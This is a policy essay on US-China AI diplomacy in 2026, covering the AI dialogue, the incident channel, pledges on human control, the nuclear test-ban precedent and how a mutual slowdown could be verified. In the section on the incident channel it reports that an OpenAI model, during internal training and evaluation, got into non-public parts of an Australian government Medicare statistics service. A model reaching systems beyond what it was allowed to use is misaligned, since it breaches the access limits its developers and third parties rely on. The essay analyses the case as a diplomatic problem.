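Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, has called for guardrails and brakes on AI. The call for brakes sounds closer to a slowdown than anything in the official summaries, though it could also mean safety measures that allow fast development. Trump rejected the idea the day after Xi's visit ended, saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot."

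The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists them seventh. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

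The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name sounds more ambitious than the forum is, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House says the two leaders agreed to use this term, but the Chinese government's own account, published a day later, used "AI" throughout. Even if Xi did agree, his officials did not adopt the term, which is a reason for caution when only Americans report that he has agreed to something.

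Beijing was more eager than Trump to present the dialogue as a first step. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called continued talks with the United States an important path to AI that benefits everyone, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). A few days later The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down cooperation with China and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

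### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to cover rented computing power abroad. The same day, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. According to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026), the spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that no one should divide AI along ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles". But she didn't threaten to cancel the meeting, and it went ahead on the day the new chip rule took effect.

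According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This matters more than a similar line in a ministry document because it comes from Xi himself. Xinhua does not mention guardrails or military AI.

The American account was more specific. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but did not specify them. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

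The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The first version would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to hit, and would interfere with the "intelligentised" warfare in China's Five-Year Plan. The second would cover little more than the order to attack, which no government is likely to delegate anyway. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

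| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel for reporting incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Misuse of AI | Not in the White House's statement on the dialogue | The leaders agreed to prevent it jointly, according to the foreign minister |
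| Comparing ways to test models before release | Bessent expected it | Not in the published list |
| Human control, November | Bessent applied it to military decisions | Xi applied it to AI in general |
| Guardrails, November | "Joint guardrails" | Not mentioned |

The White House's September wording in the table comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the point about misuse comes from The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

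### Did the November dialogue happen?

Neither government is known to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. On 8 October, a journalist asked Mao when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the "competent department", without naming one, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date by 17 November.

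The Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange. Bessent had said a week earlier that the meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews. If it was the exchange, the two leaders discussed AI along with tariffs, Taiwan and oil shipments, and had little time to discuss model testing. Officials may also have met without announcing it. Either way, the dialogue has no known results of its own.

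The two governments have agreed to an incident channel, but neither has said who will staff it, what counts as an incident, or what the other side should do after a warning. EconoTimes mentions a case that shows the difficulty. In June 2026, an OpenAI model being trained and evaluated inside the company got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, Washington would have had to either report an apparently harmless intrusion and admit that an American company had lost control of its model, or stay silent and risk Beijing discovering the intrusion on its own.

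Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compared the channel with the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that the United States and China lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one, so one might mistake a technical accident for an attack. A working channel would be useful even to governments that refused any limit on AI, so agreeing to one is little evidence that Beijing would accept a slowdown.

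### What Beijing wants in return

China has not published a list of conditions for limiting AI, but its officials repeatedly raise equal standing, the United Nations and American technology restrictions.

Foreign minister Wang Yi explained the first principle, fairness and reciprocity, after the September visit. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says that fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" and reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other. He was talking about the whole relationship, but the principle rules out Amodei's condition that democracies keep their lead. In November, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent described the basis of the relationship as "balance and reciprocity", but he did not use Wang's definitions.

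Beijing seems more flexible about the United Nations. On 28 September, Guo stressed the UN's central role and, in the same answer, welcomed talks with the United States alone. China also agreed to the incident channel without involving the UN. So it probably wants the UN to have a part in any worldwide system without insisting that every arrangement go through it. Trump's opposition to global regulation is the bigger obstacle here.

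Relief from chip controls is the hardest condition to judge. Beijing clearly doesn't require it for talks, because Xi kept talking while Washington tightened the rules. Beijing could still require it before accepting a limit, because an equal slowdown with the controls in place would keep China in second place and short of chips.

However, the obvious offer, American chips, may not tempt Beijing much. Bessent told CNBC that he saw a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 as the Chinese tried to build their own chips. A government that is turning down the second-best American chips probably wouldn't accept a slowdown in exchange for more of them. It might accept one for foreign memory, or for the machines that make advanced chips, since these would end its dependence. But Washington would be most reluctant to offer those, because if China cheated, Washington could stop supplying finished chips,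 but China would keep the factories.

### How China stopped testing nuclear weapons

China has agreed to limit a dangerous technology before, after rejecting an earlier limit. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, called the treaty a "big fraud" by countries that wanted to keep their monopoly. It tested its first bomb the following year, never signed the treaty, and carried out the world's last atmospheric nuclear test in 1980.

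Talks on banning all nuclear tests began in Geneva in January 1994. The United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing, but China tested six more times during the negotiations, apparently to finish smaller warheads for its new missiles. It also asked for an exception for "peaceful" explosions but dropped the request in June 1996. China held its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

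The parallel with AI seems straightforward. Beijing denounces limits while it is behind, hurries to finish what it needs during the talks, and signs afterwards. Xin Qiang's complaint about rules that "lock in existing technological advantages" is much like the objection in the Chinese statement of 1963. If Beijing follows the same course on AI, it will reject a mutual slowdown for now and become more interested as its own models and chips improve.

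But China had not caught up with the United States when it signed the nuclear test ban in 1996. It had tested 45 times and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban left the Americans with far more data for designing weapons by computer. China signed because it had enough for deterrence, which requires only some warheads that would survive an attack. A government that wants AI mainly for its economy might likewise decide that it has enough well before it catches up, though one that believes in superintelligence might never decide that while a rival is ahead.

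The timing is less encouraging, because the second treaty came 33 years after the first and has never taken effect. China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. American officials have accused China of conducting very small secret tests since then, which Beijing denies.

### How to check a mutual slowdown

Training an AI produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves that let other countries detect a large nuclear explosion. An inspector would have to know how many chips a country has, where they are, and what they are used for.

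Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so a count of those chips could begin with their sales records. Each country would then declare its stock, and inspectors would check serial numbers against the declaration. Smuggling makes this difficult. Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of 660,000 smuggled H100s at the end of 2025, but the true number could be hundreds of thousands higher or lower.

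Suppose a treaty banned any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the level at which California's 2025 law on frontier models begins to apply. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the data centre at Horinger, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would need almost a year to reach the limit. All the smuggled chips, if someone could connect them, would need about six weeks. In practice they would take much longer because they are scattered and of different kinds, but inspectors who missed them would still overlook a large amount of computing power.

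**Inspecting data centres.** Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Inspectors could look at how the chips are connected, because training one large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group of chips can usually answer a question on its own. A treaty could therefore let companies serve customers on small, separate groups of chips with only slow connections between them. Companies would object to the cost, and both governments would worry about spies posing as inspectors.

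**Reporting large training runs.** Each government could require its companies to declare a run in advance and give the other side a summary. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such reports. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched. The developer could keep most of its data private. Any limit on the number of calculations in a run would need regular revision, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer.

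| Measure | Washington's position | Beijing's position |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Licenses exports, but has not offered to declare American stocks | No known offer |
| Inspecting data centres | No known offer | No known offer |
| Reporting large training runs | Biden required reports to the American government, and Trump cancelled this in 2025 | No known offer |
| Comparing testing methods | Expects it in the dialogue | Has not confirmed it publicly |
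| Reporting serious incidents | Agreed in principle | Agreed in principle |

The only measure both governments have accepted lets each decide what to reveal. China's record in talks on the nuclear test ban treaty suggests that it would bargain hard over other measures. It pressed for a high bar for inspections, and under the treaty 30 of the 51 countries on the executive council would have to approve one. Beijing would also be suspicious of devices that report a chip's location, since the CAC summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 after American politicians had proposed such tracking.

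The governments could develop verification tools before agreeing to use them. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND, an American research organisation, recommends that Washington fund technology to verify possible agreements because no one yet knows whether countries can restrain AI together. RAND's possible strategies include a verified worldwide halt above a set threshold and a joint programme in which China and the United States would pool their compute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is closer to spending everything on speeding up AI and nothing on ways to restrain it.

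### Is a slowdown agreement within reach?

The best evidence for optimism is that Beijing has kept talking despite bad conditions. Xi endorsed human control of AI three days after new chip restrictions, and his diplomats describe the dialogue more warmly than Trump does. An American is the only leader known to have publicly refused "brakes" at these meetings. Washington has not made the Chinese an offer, so it is too early to say, as Bessent did in September, that they won't pause.

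China's shortage of compute also gives it a practical reason to want a deal. If Beijing expects to fall further behind, it could be better off with an agreement that held the Americans back too than with an open race. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that the two sides start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information.

The counterargument is that Beijing has not yet agreed to any major sacrifice. It has promised to keep people in charge of decisions that its leaders would never have given up, and to pass on warnings when it chooses. Bessent's description of the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Wang's definition of fairness also conflicts directly with the American wish to stay ahead. To agree on a slowdown, either Washington would have to accept a smaller lead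 or Beijing would have to accept second place. The two governments could leave that choice unsettled in a vaguely worded communiqué, but they would have to make it once inspectors started counting chips.

An honest count of the chips would embarrass both governments. Beijing would have to either declare hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, which would mean admitting that its companies had evaded American law, or begin the treaty with a false statement. Washington could offer an amnesty, but that would reward the smuggling it has spent years trying to stop.

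A narrow limit on AI that improves itself, which both Amodei and Gao Wen might accept, could be easier to negotiate. But it would be harder to check than a limit on large training runs. Zhipu's first experiment used an agent to rewrite software so that a model ran faster, which looks much like ordinary programming. An inspector could miss this kind of work even after counting every chip in the building.
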